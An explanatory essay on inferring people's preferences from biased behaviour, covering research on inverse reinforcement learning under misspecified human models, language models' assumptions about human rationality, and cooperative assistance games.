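Suppose café A is open half the time, and Anna values finding it open at 1 and finding it shut at 0. If she is an optimist with ω = 1, she plans as though it were open 73 per cent of the time. If she is a pessimist with ω = −1, she plans as though it were open 27 per cent of the time.

For the illusion of control, the update raises each probability to a power n and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a move works four times in five, a person with n = 2 expects it to work 94 per cent of the time. A person with n = 0.1 expects it to work 53 per cent of the time, and so believes their actions hardly matter.

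### A biased person can be easier to read

In the first experiment, the simulated people acted in 20 randomly generated decision processes, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three of the states each had one of four possible rewards, giving 64 possible reward functions. The machine watched 3, 15 or 30 moves and used Bayes' rule to compute the exact probability of each reward function, so approximation error could not distort the comparison.

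The score was the log loss, −ln P(true reward function), averaged over many runs. It is 0 if the machine gives the true reward function a probability of 1, and 0.69 if it gives it a probability of one half. A machine that learned nothing and gave each of the 64 candidates an equal probability would score 4.16.

Chan and colleagues found that when the machine knew exactly which bias a person had and how strong it was, every bias except the one from prospect theory led to better inference at some setting than perfect rationality did. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. The advantage of biased people grew with the number of moves. With 30 moves, optimists with ω = 3.16 were the easiest to learn from, followed by people with n = 0.1, who think they have almost no control (the reverse of an illusion of control), and then by softmax choosers with β = 10.

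Bias improved inference only at some settings. Many others made it worse, especially the extreme ones, and nobody can choose how biased the people around a machine are. The differences were statistically significant, but with about 800,000 simulated demonstrations, even a trivial difference would have been.

The second experiment gave similar results in a less artificial setting, a five-by-five grid of ice with holes in it. Falling into a hole carried a penalty of 10, two squares held prizes worth between 0 and 4, and one move in five slid off to the side. In one layout, a rational walker always took the long way round a hole to reach a prize worth 4, whether the smaller prize nearby was worth 1 or nothing. A walker who planned only five steps ahead went to the smaller prize if it was worth anything, so an observer could tell from the route whether it was. In another layout, a rational walker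 backed away from a hole whatever the prizes were worth, while an optimist risked falling in and headed for the larger prize.

### Two drivers who merge in the same way

The third experiment used a driving simulator. A driver wants to keep up speed and also to merge into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling. The machine is given the driver's whole reward function except the weight on speed, which has four possible values. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

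| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred to true weights (1 = same direction) | Reward earned with inferred weights (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Assigning equal probability to the four possible weights gives a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, so the machine that watched the longest-sighted driver learned almost nothing. That driver moves in between the two cars and stays there, however much speed matters. A driver who plans 3 steps ahead does the same if speed matters little, but leaves the road to overtake the front car if it matters a lot. How much speed matters is therefore easier to infer from the driver who plans badly.

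Information theory provides a measure of this. The entropy H(θ) is the machine's uncertainty about the reward function θ before it sees anything, and H(θ|π) is the average uncertainty left once it knows the person's policy π. The difference between them is the mutual information:

I(θ;π) = H(θ) − H(θ|π)

No method of inference can, on average, reduce the log loss by more than the mutual information, which is 0 if all four kinds of driver merge in the same way. If two kinds overtake and two merge, the remaining uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.693, very close to the score for 3 steps. If only one kind overtakes, the machine can identify that driver but is otherwise left with three candidates, so the average uncertainty is ¾ ln 3, or 0.824. This matches the score for 5 steps, so presumably only the driver who cared most about speed overtook at that horizon.

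The last two columns come from a separate test with a more practical method, which produces a single best estimate of the weights. Chan and colleagues made its search easier by starting it at the true weights. The estimate closest to the truth did not earn the most reward, so more accurate inference does not always lead to better driving. All three drivers were also short-sighted. If a planning step is one simulator step, or a tenth of a second, even the best driver looked only 0.7 seconds ahead.

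Chan and colleagues also prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one option is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth 0. A rational person takes the first option whatever θ is, but the exact choice probabilities of a softmax chooser with a known β reveal θ.

The proof assumes that the machine is given the person's whole policy, but a real machine has to estimate it from a limited number of choices. At β = 1, a person with θ = 5 takes the worse option about once in 150 choices, and a person with θ = 6 about once in 400. The machine would need to observe hundreds of choices to tell them apart.

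A machine that copied the rational person would not need an estimate of θ until the setting changed. Suppose the person now faces a gamble that pays θ with probability 2/7 and loses 1 otherwise. The person should take it if θ is 3 or more and refuse it if θ is 2 or less. A machine that had observed only rational choices in the old setting would have no basis for recommending either.

### When the machine assumes noise

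In all these comparisons the machine had the right model of the person. Chan and colleagues then gave it the usual assumption, a softmax with β = 10, while the people stayed as biased as before. In the random decision processes and the driving simulator, this wrong model harmed inference far more than any difference between biases did. In some cases the machine would have done better to keep its prior and ignore the person's behaviour.

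In one example, a short-sighted walker on an icy grid goes to a small prize at the bottom because the prize at the top is too far away to be part of the walker's plan. A machine that models the walker as noisily rational assumes the walker considered both prizes, so it infers that the top one cannot be worth much more than the bottom one.

An invented example shows how this can be worse than learning nothing. Suppose the bottom prize is three steps away and worth 1. The top prize is six steps away and worth either 1 or 4, with equal probability. The walker looks only four steps ahead and so goes to the bottom prize whatever the top one is worth. The table treats the walk as a single choice between the two prizes and ignores discounting.

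| What the machine assumes | Probability it gives to a top prize of 4 | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its prior | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Walker looks four steps ahead | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.09 | 1.27 |
| Softmax, β = 10 | Less than one in a trillion | 14.7 |

Under the right model, the walk is no evidence about the top prize. The softmax treats it as evidence, and the higher β is, the stronger that evidence seems. If the top prize is worth 4, the machine with β = 10 has almost ruled out the true value after one walk.

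This result seems to conflict with the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, in which assuming noisy rationality worked reasonably well for people who were both myopic and drawn to intense moments. One reason is that Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to each person, whereas Chan and colleagues fixed it at 10. Judging by the table, a lower value would have limited the damage.

The two groups also used different measures of error, log loss and regret. Log loss has no upper limit and heavily penalizes a machine that is confidently wrong. Under regret, a machine can be very wrong about one prize and lose nothing if the machine would have gone to the other prize anyway. The finding that inference can be worse than the prior therefore matters most for a machine that relies on its own confidence, for instance to decide when to stop asking questions.

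### How good the model has to be

Nobody has an exact model of anyone's biases, so Chan and colleagues also tested models that were only roughly right. In many cases, a machine that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noise. Some of the short-sighted people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, while others discounted the future too steeply. Even a machine that mistook one kind for the other did better than one that used the softmax noise model.

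The example of the walker on the ice suggests why. The top prize is six steps away, so a machine correctly concludes that the walk is no evidence about the top prize whether it assumes the walker can see three, four or five steps ahead. It goes wrong only if it assumes that the walker can see six steps or more, or cannot see even the bottom prize. These results are averages, though, and in the worst case a small error in the model can do great harm.

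A rough model of the bias is usually enough to avoid the loss from assuming noise, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a machine needs a precise one to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. Their simulated people each had one bias of constant strength, while real people have several at once. The simulated worlds were also small, except for the driving simulator, which tested only short-sightedness. Shah and colleagues had gained much less when they learned biases from data, which they blamed on their network's approximate planning. The exact calculations by Chan and colleagues show how much a machine would gain from a perfect model, but not how to get one in practice.

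Chan and colleagues are still optimistic, because it is probably easier to learn how people err than to make them rational. They even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This might work in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real road, since the informative drivers in the merging task were the ones who left the road.

Researchers can assign a language model preferences without controlling how it decides, which makes it a test subject somewhere between a simulated planner and a person. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave language models 24 personas that differed in how much they cared about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these aims conflicted. The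 researchers inferred each player's preferences together with its discounting, short-sightedness, tendency to repeat itself and random lapses.

This method predicted choices outside the fitted data better than one that assumed optimal planning. The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions, though not in every game or for every model. The match is only a rough check on accuracy, since a language model told to care about the environment may not act as though it does.

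### Whether language models expect people to be rational

Language models also rely on assumptions about why people act as they do, for example when advising someone on a career or a quarrel. They have no explicit planner for an engineer to inspect, so researchers have to infer these assumptions from the models' predictions.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how well models that were current in 2024 could predict people's choices between gambles. The 9,831 problems involved choices such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule that always takes the higher average payoff. People's actual choices correlated at 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When they asked GPT-4o to make the same predictions for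 monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what the people had done.

Strictly speaking, GPT-4o predicted that people would be neutral about risk, and avoiding risk isn't necessarily a mistake, as the stable tower of cups showed. The pattern also depended on step-by-step reasoning. Without it, the predictions were erratic, and GPT-4 Turbo's sometimes seemed unaffected by the probabilities.

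A second task tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The models saw pairs of choices between groups of sweets and judged which choice showed the stronger liking for a particular sweet. For example, taking only that sweet and turning down two others shows a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.95 with that of a Bayesian observer that assumes people are noisily rational, and at 0.97 with the ranking that people gave. With electric shocks in place of sweets, the correlations fell to 0.74 and 0.87.

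GPT-4o therefore interpreted choices much as people do, and people tend to assume that others are rational. This could make the error hard to correct through human feedback, because a rater who shares the assumption will find the model's interpretation sensible.

Economists have since tested newer models with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, often two thirds. With that fraction, if the others choose at random, their average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is 22. If all the players are perfectly rational and know that the others are too, the best guess is 0. Real players usually stop after a step or two of this reasoning, so a player who guesses 0 usually loses.

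The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models in this study. The models often lost by playing "too smart", which HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* attributes to their overestimating how logical people are. This is plausible, but the game is famous, and a model might also guess low because its training data included the textbook solution.

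In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) set newer models against records of human players in the two-thirds version of the game. The best model won 17 per cent of sessions, Claude Opus 5 won 16 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 per cent. GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason step by step, was among the best. How poor these results are depends on group size, since a player in a group of ten would win a tenth of the sessions by luck alone.

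Huang and colleagues also compared the spread of the models' predictions with the spread of people's responses across nine tasks involving games, surveys and personal traits. For six leading general-purpose models, the standard deviation of the predictions was between 0.53 and 0.70 times that of the human responses. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human average but had the narrowest spread. Predicting too little variety is a different fault from predicting rational behavior, because a model that predicted the same mistake for everyone would also have too narrow a spread. It could still lead to wrong inferences, since a model that underestimates how much people vary may give too much weight to an ordinary difference between them.

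Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, provide evidence about where such faults come from. They collected nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 people in psychology experiments, and measured how much probability open language models gave to each response. Models trained only to predict text predicted the responses better than the same models after training as assistants. The gap was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But among instruction-following models in the Qwen family, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that models learn human biases from text and that later training for correct answers overwrites them.

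Liu and colleagues measured how closely a model's predictions match perfectly rational choice, but neither of these 2026 studies does. Other recent work tests the choices models make for themselves. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that leading reasoning models chose between gambles almost as a rational maximiser would. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), most models were close to risk-neutral in realistic scenarios, though Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen. A model that chooses rationally may still predict that people won't, so these results are only indirect evidence of how models predict people's choices.

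Further training can improve the predictions. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a language model trained on records of psychology experiments, predicted people's behavior on new tasks better than the model it was built from, by 0.28 standard deviations. But such a model, like the network that Shah and colleagues trained from scratch, might predict correctly that the smoker will smoke again tomorrow and still have learned almost nothing about what the smoker wants.

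## How large an inference error a small modelling error can cause

In simulations by Chan and colleagues, small errors in the model of a person usually did little harm, though some worst cases were bad. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, argue that such cases are unlikely in practice and that better models of people will generally lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Both sides offer proofs, which are compatible but use different assumptions about which reward functions a person can have and different definitions of a large error.

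### How far a model is from the truth

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a model of a person by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ π\*(a) ln(π\*(a) / π̃(a))

Here π\*(a) is the true probability that the person takes action a, π̃(a) is the probability the model assigns to that action, and the sum runs over all actions. The divergence measures how much, on average, the model underrates the actions the person really takes. Suppose Anna goes to café A on 80 per cent of days. A model that predicts 75 per cent has a divergence of 0.007, and one that predicts 50 per cent has a divergence of 0.19. If the model assigns zero probability to something she sometimes does, the divergence is infinite.

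The reward function contains one or more unknown numbers, θ. The machine estimates θ by choosing the value that makes the observed actions most probable under its model. The inference error is the squared distance between this estimate and the true θ.

### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Suppose a person can set a heating dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and θ is the setting that suits them best. The machine observes them choose 0.9 and infers that θ is about 0.9. In fact θ is 0.1, and the person behaves as the machine's model predicts for that value, except that they are ten times as likely as the model predicts to choose a setting within an interval of width 0.0001 around 0.9. If the model's probability density there is 0.5, the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model is only 0.0007, but the estimate of θ is wrong by 0.8.

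Hong and colleagues prove that a small modelling error can cause a large inference error in any problem with continuous actions. For any assumed model, any set of observations and any divergence above zero, they can construct a person who diverges from the model by less than that and whose reward function the machine gets badly wrong. No action has a higher probability density for this person than the observed ones. The theorem as printed puts the squared error above half of the largest possible. The proof supports only a quarter, which is still a large error. An estimate in the middle of the range is never more than half the range from the truth, so its squared error is never more than a quarter of the largest possible.

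They don't expect to meet such a person, because the person's quirk would have to coincide with exactly the actions the machine happened to observe. In the dial example, the person would choose a setting inside the sliver only about once in 2,000 times, so the misleading observation would itself be rare.

### When small errors stay small

The quirk works because the person's behaviour changes abruptly at one value of θ. Hong and colleagues rule this out by assuming strong log-concavity. Take any action, and plot the logarithm of its probability against θ. The condition requires the graph to be a single hill that curves downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some constant c. There can be no second peak far from the first and no flat ground. If both the true policy and the assumed one meet this condition, then

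expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is now the average divergence over the states that the person visits.

When the machine has plenty of data, it chooses its estimate over the true θ because its model makes the person's actions more probable there. The average gain in log-probability is at most D, because even a perfect prediction would improve on the model at the true θ by only D. If the average log-probability curves downward around the estimate with curvature at least c, then at the true θ, a distance d away, it is at least cd²/2 lower. So cd²/2 is at most D, and d² is at most 2D/c.

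For Anna, let θ be how much more she values café A than café B, with θ between −2 and 2. Under a softmax model with β = 1, c is 0.105. If the model predicts that she goes to A on 75 per cent of days at her true θ, but she goes on 80 per cent, the theorem limits the error to 0.37. The actual error is 0.29, since her true θ is 1.10 and the machine infers 1.39. If θ could be anywhere between −5 and 5, c would fall to 0.0066, because the log-likelihood barely curves where she nearly always picks the same café, and the limit would rise to 1.45.

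The condition can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give the example of a person in the middle of a three-by-three grid. Going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. If the best alternative is worth 6 and β = 1, the person goes up with probability 0.95 when θ is 1, 0.27 when it is 5 and 0.95 when it is 9. Seeing them go up therefore gives a likelihood with two peaks, one at low values of θ and one at high values, and a slight error in the model could lead the machine to choose the wrong peak.

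Two corollaries apply the theorem to particular biases. If the person has false beliefs about what actions lead to, the divergence is at most proportional to the largest error in those beliefs. If the person is short-sighted, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

where γ\* is the person's discount factor and γ̃ is the one that the machine assumes. The limit shrinks steadily to zero as the assumption improves, but it can be very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 500. For comparison, a person who always took an action to which the model gave a one-in-a-million chance would produce a divergence of 14.

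### Tests with simulated and real players

The experiments were more encouraging than these limits. In three small grids, simulated people could stop at a safe square worth 1 or take a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3, and three in ten of their moves went astray. The machine had to infer the goal's value while wrongly assuming that the people were noisily rational. Some underestimated the risk of slipping and headed for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and preferred the nearer square. In all three grids, a small divergence between the assumed and actual behaviour led to a small error in the inferred value.

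In the second test, the machine had to infer the position of the landing pad in the game Lunar Lander. Simulated pilots who misjudged the power of their thrusters, or who had not finished learning the game, gave the same result. Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people, who tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human policy. The machine's model started as near-optimal play. As the researchers mixed in more of the human policy, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model could cause a large one in the inferred position.

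This is good evidence that disastrous inference errors are not routine, but the tests were easy in two ways. The machine had to infer only one number each time, which makes it unlikely that different reward functions would explain the same behaviour. Mixing the human policy into the model also moves it directly towards the truth. A researcher improving a real model will usually correct one bias and leave others in place, and the tests don't show that each such correction reduces the inference error.

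### Judging reward functions by how they rank policies

Skalse and Abate ask what a machine could guarantee with unlimited data. The machine assumes that the person uses planner f, while the person actually uses planner g. It sees the policy g(R) of a person with reward function R, and finds a reward function R′ for which f(R′) is the same policy. The 2024 version of their definition sets three conditions for f to be ε-robust to g. R and R′ must never be more than ε apart, the machine must also come within ε when its planner is correct, and f must be able to produce every policy that g can.

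What "apart" means matters a great deal. If one person prefers A by 0.1 and another prefers B by 0.1, their reward functions differ by only 0.2 but recommend opposite choices. If one prefers A by 10 and another by 20, the numbers differ by 10 and the recommendations are the same. Skalse and Abate therefore compare how two reward functions rank all possible policies. Their distance ignores everything that leaves the ranking unchanged:

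- multiplying all rewards by a positive number
- adding terms that cancel out along every route, like the ones at Anna's street corner
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average

The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same and 1 if they are exactly reversed. A reward function that ranks everything equally is at a distance of 0.5 from any reward function that does not. A small distance limits how much a person could lose if a machine pursued the inferred reward function instead of the true one.

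### Which mistakes are harmless

By this standard, a wrong β does no harm. If Anna's β is 1 and the machine assumes 2, it infers rewards half as large as the true ones, which rank all policies in the same order. A wrong β did do damage in earlier simulations, but there the machine had seen only a few choices or had to pick from a short list of reward functions. Skalse and Abate assume that the machine has seen enough to know the policy exactly, that it can scale the rewards freely, and that β is the same in every state. For a machine that uses the softmax, a wrong β is the only kind of error that is certain to leave the ranking of all policies unchanged.

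A machine that only needs to identify the best policies can tolerate more modelling error. It will succeed if, in each state, the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, however they choose among the other actions. This result covers many biases, but not the case of the smoker who wants to quit. A machine that assumes people always choose perfectly does not have this tolerance.

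A small error in the discount factor can reverse a choice. Suppose café A offers Anna a card that takes 181 units of reward from her today and gives her 200 in a year. She ought to discount at 0.91 a year, which makes the card worth 0.91 × 200 − 181 = 1. If she is slightly too impatient and discounts at 0.90, the card seems to be worth −1, so she turns it down. The table shows what a machine infers if it watches her respond to many such offers and assumes a discount factor of 0.91.

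| Cost now, benefit in a year | Machine's mistake | How often Anna accepts | Inferred value of the card | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 181, 200 | Assumes β = 2 when it is 1 | 73% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 181, 200 | Does not know she discounts at 0.90 | 27% | −1 | 1 |
| 8.1, 10 | Does not know she discounts at 0.90 | 71% | 0.9 | 1 |

The mistake of 0.01 in the discount factor reverses the recommendation, while the large mistake about β leaves it unchanged. The discount factor mistake hardly matters for the small card in the last row, because it makes the inferred value wrong by 0.01 times the delayed benefit. It therefore changes the recommendation only when a large cost and a large benefit nearly cancel.

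In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor need not give a nearly correct ranking, contrary to their guess a year earlier. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible unless the person's actions have no effect on what happens next. The proof applies to perfect planners, softmax planners and nearly any other planner with a constant discount factor. It is still unknown whether anything similar holds for hyperbolic discounting.

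They prove the same for a wrong model of what actions lead to. In one example, someone who tries to go right on a slippery grid moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right. Both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, and with matching penalties on the left they produce the same behaviour. On a floor that isn't slippery, the first favours going right and the second favours going left. So if a machine is wrong about how slippery the person thinks the floor is, it can infer the reverse of what the person wants.

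If each diagonal slip had only a 1 per cent chance of happening, the second reward function would have to give 99 for a diagonal move to offset the −1. A smaller mistake therefore needs larger rewards to cause a reversal.

Skalse and Abate also consider small changes in the policy itself, whatever their cause, and prove that no planner whose behaviour varies smoothly with the reward function is robust to them. Suppose Anna prefers A by only 0.001, so that at β = 1 she chooses it 50.02 per cent of the time. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.98 per cent, the machine infers the opposite preference. Excluding reward functions with very small numbers does not help, because a reward function can contain large terms that cancel out and leave only a faint preference.

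### What each side can say to the other

Skalse and Abate make three criticisms of the earlier work. Squared distance is a poor guide to whether a reward function is safe to act on. The proofs assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. Strong log-concavity is a hard condition to interpret, and Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined.

The card example shows how much the first criticism matters. Suppose the machine is given the benefit, 200, and has to infer only the cost. It will infer 183, when the true cost is 181. The error is only about 1 per cent, so the inference succeeds by squared distance, but it fails completely by the ranking of policies, because the machine now advises Anna against a card she should buy. Neither verdict is obviously wrong. Following the advice loses her only 1 unit, which is small beside the sums involved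 but is the entire difference between buying and not buying.

Hong and colleagues partly anticipated this objection and acknowledged that better measures exist. They compared the rewards directly because nobody knows where a machine will later use them, and some environments would magnify small differences between them. The choice matters less in their tests, because an error in the position of a landing pad is easy to interpret.

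The other two criticisms are closely connected. If a reward function may include terms that cancel out, the hill is flat in their direction, so no positive c exists and the best-fitting reward function is not unique. Hong and colleagues' assumptions therefore exclude the reward functions that Skalse and Abate use in their proofs about the discount factor. Hong and colleagues treat this ambiguity as a separate problem from modelling error, but the proofs show that the two interact, because terms that cancel under one discount factor no longer cancel under another.

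A defender of the hopeful view can reply that Skalse and Abate test for the worst case. A planner fails to meet their definition if a single pair of reward functions causes trouble, even if the machine would do well with nearly all others. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest limiting the definition to plausible reward functions. For example, if only one kind of step earns a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best, and the proof about discounting no longer applies. But an engineer who rules out some reward functions has to be sure that the person's true one is not among them.

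### Options the person did not have

A machine can also be wrong about what a person could have chosen. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), who found that this kind of error can be catastrophic. This can happen even with an ordinary reward function. Suppose Anna prefers A to B by 1 and has a β of 1, but the machine wrongly assumes that A is always open. If A is shut one day in five, she goes there on 58 per cent of days, and the machine infers that she prefers it by 0.34. If A is shut half the time, she goes there on 37 per cent of days, and the machine infers that she prefers B.

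Overlooking an option may do less harm. If Anna could also have gone to café C but the machine's model omits it, the machine can still compare A and B correctly, because the softmax predicts the same ratio of visits to A and B with or without C. The machine only misses what it could have learned from her turning C down. This prediction fails when C closely resembles A or B.

### People who act as if they wanted something slightly different

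With some modelling errors, a person behaves exactly as the machine's model predicts for somebody with a slightly different reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the softmax model, only these errors keep the inferred ranking within a given distance of the true one.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss that such an error can cause. Their machine learns from demonstrations in several environments and then plans in each of them. They assume that a single reward function, close to the true one, explains the person's behaviour in all the environments. Up to a constant factor, the machine's loss is then at most the sum of two parts. The first comes from limited data and shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second is the person's own loss from acting on the nearby reward function instead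 of the true one, and it remains however many demonstrations the machine receives.

A wrong β is a special case because it only rescales the rewards. The resulting loss is at most proportional to the square of the relative error in β, so the upper bound is four times as high for a 20 per cent error as for a 10 per cent error. The loss was zero for Skalse and Abate but not for Villin and colleagues, who score a policy by its reward plus a bonus for randomness, so rescaling the rewards changes their weight relative to the bonus.

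The proof covers only very small modelling errors. With ten steps, β = 1 and features of length at most 1, it applies only if the weights of the nearby reward function differ from the true ones by at most 1/110 (about 0.009). If the true weights have a length of 1 and behaviour can reveal all of them, this limits the error in β to less than 1 per cent. The proof also requires one reward function to fit every environment, which is demanding. Anna's short foresight led her to B from the office and to A from the station, as if her preferences depended on where she started.

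### What would decide the matter

In a single environment, a machine may never detect that its model is wrong. Skalse and Abate note that the softmax can reproduce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, if the reward function can take any form. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the model is right. Using several environments tests the model, because a wrong model may need a different reward function to fit the behaviour in each.

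Variety in the environments also removes some of the ambiguity that the pessimistic proofs depend on. In simulations by Villin and colleagues, the machine learned from 100 demonstrations and then planned in 1,000 new environments. Its worst loss averaged 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, and 0.03 when it chose among ten diverse environments. But the simulated experts followed the assumed model exactly, so the simulations did not test how well variety protects against a wrong model.

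An experiment on people could come closer to settling the dispute. Researchers would assign each participant a reward function with several parts, including costs and benefits that arrive at different times, and record their choices in several environments. They would then infer the rewards with a series of models, each correcting one more known bias, and measure how much reward a machine loses when it uses each inference to plan in a new environment. If the loss falls with nearly every correction, engineers can follow Hong and colleagues and keep improving their models. If the loss often jumps after a correction that improves the model's predictions, a better model of people does not guarantee a better inference, and a machine would need some other check before acting on the inferred rewards.

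## Machine partners that expect a rational, cooperative human

A wrong model of a person can do further harm when the person and the machine work together, because each acts on what it expects of the other. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described such work as a game, which later papers call an assistance game. The paper identified two flaws in a machine that infers a person's reward function by watching and then adopts it. First, a robot whose owner wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself. Second, an owner who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot little and may not show it where the spare coffee is.

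### The game and its solution

An assistance game is a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a robot, whose actions together determine the chance of reaching each next state. A parameter θ describes what the human wants, and both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ the robot's. At the start, chance draws the first state and θ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. From then on, both see the state and each other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together maximise the expected value of

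Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)

The robot gains by learning θ because its own reward depends on θ. The human also gains when the robot learns θ, so she has a reason to teach it.

In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches her, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But if the robot saw two staples, it would make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas if it saw one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and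 0.55. If she ignored the robot, she would do so only when θ was exactly 0.5.

This solution requires the human to be rational and to know how the robot will interpret her. The robot must also know that she is choosing with that in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their best pair of policies assumes perfect coordination before the human learns θ, and that nobody can program a person to follow her policy.

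Teaching can help a robot even if the robot does not expect to be taught. In one set of simulations, a robot watched someone cross a grid and inferred the rewards by the maximum-entropy method, which assumes that people act for the reward alone. An ordinary expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A simulated teacher who also visited the second-best area left the robot with a better estimate and lower regret. The teacher did best when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise in the person's choices, because a robot learns little from choices it assumes are either random or perfect.

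### One walk, two meanings

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a simple case in which the same action means different things. A robot has to work out whether people may walk on the grass, given that they may walk on the pavement. If the grass is forbidden, everyone keeps to the pavement. If it is allowed and the two routes are equally good, someone who is just walking home takes each route half the time, while someone who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass.

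Suppose that the robot starts with even odds and sees a person take the pavement.

| What the robot assumes | Chance of pavement if grass is allowed | Chance of pavement if grass is forbidden | Probability that grass is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is just walking home | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| The person is teaching | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The robot that expected a lesson has ruled out the grass because of a random choice if the person was only walking home. The robot that expected no lesson learns too little from a person who was teaching, but its belief still moves in the right direction.

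### A noisy human in the kitchen

Assistance games are hard to solve. One approach imagines a single planner who chooses both the robot's action and a rule that assigns the human an action for each possible value of θ. If the human and the robot each have four actions and θ has four possible values, there are 4⁴ = 256 rules, so the planner has 4 × 256 = 1,024 combinations to consider at each step.

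Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the planner can skip this search. It works backwards from the end of the game, so at every step it already has a plan for how the robot will respond to each human action. The human knows θ, so this plan determines what each of her actions is worth:

Qᴴ(s, aᴴ) = Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) V(s′)

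Here V(s′) is the value of the next state to her if the robot continues with its plan for aᴴ. The planner can calculate her best action, which leaves only the robot's four actions to compare. In a game with two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11.

The same step removes the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. Instead of using only her best action, the planner can average over all her actions:

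V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(aᴴ | Qᴴ) Qᴴ(s, aᴴ)

The probabilities P can follow the softmax or any other rule based on her Q-values, but those Q-values take the robot's plan into account. So the human in this model may choose carelessly, but she knows exactly how the robot will respond to anything she does.

Malik and colleagues tested the method on a cooking task. The human and robot each add one ingredient at a time, or wait, and both receive a reward of 1 if they make the dish she wants. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, and tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot begins with meat. A human who isn't teaching may begin with any of the three ingredients if she wants soup, and with bread or meat if she wants a sandwich. If she begins with bread, the robot can infer only that the probability of soup is 0.4. In the solution to the game, she adds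 tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting adds nothing to the dish, but the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich, because she would have added tomatoes if she had wanted soup. The same robot would also start making a sandwich if the human had paused only to look for a knife.

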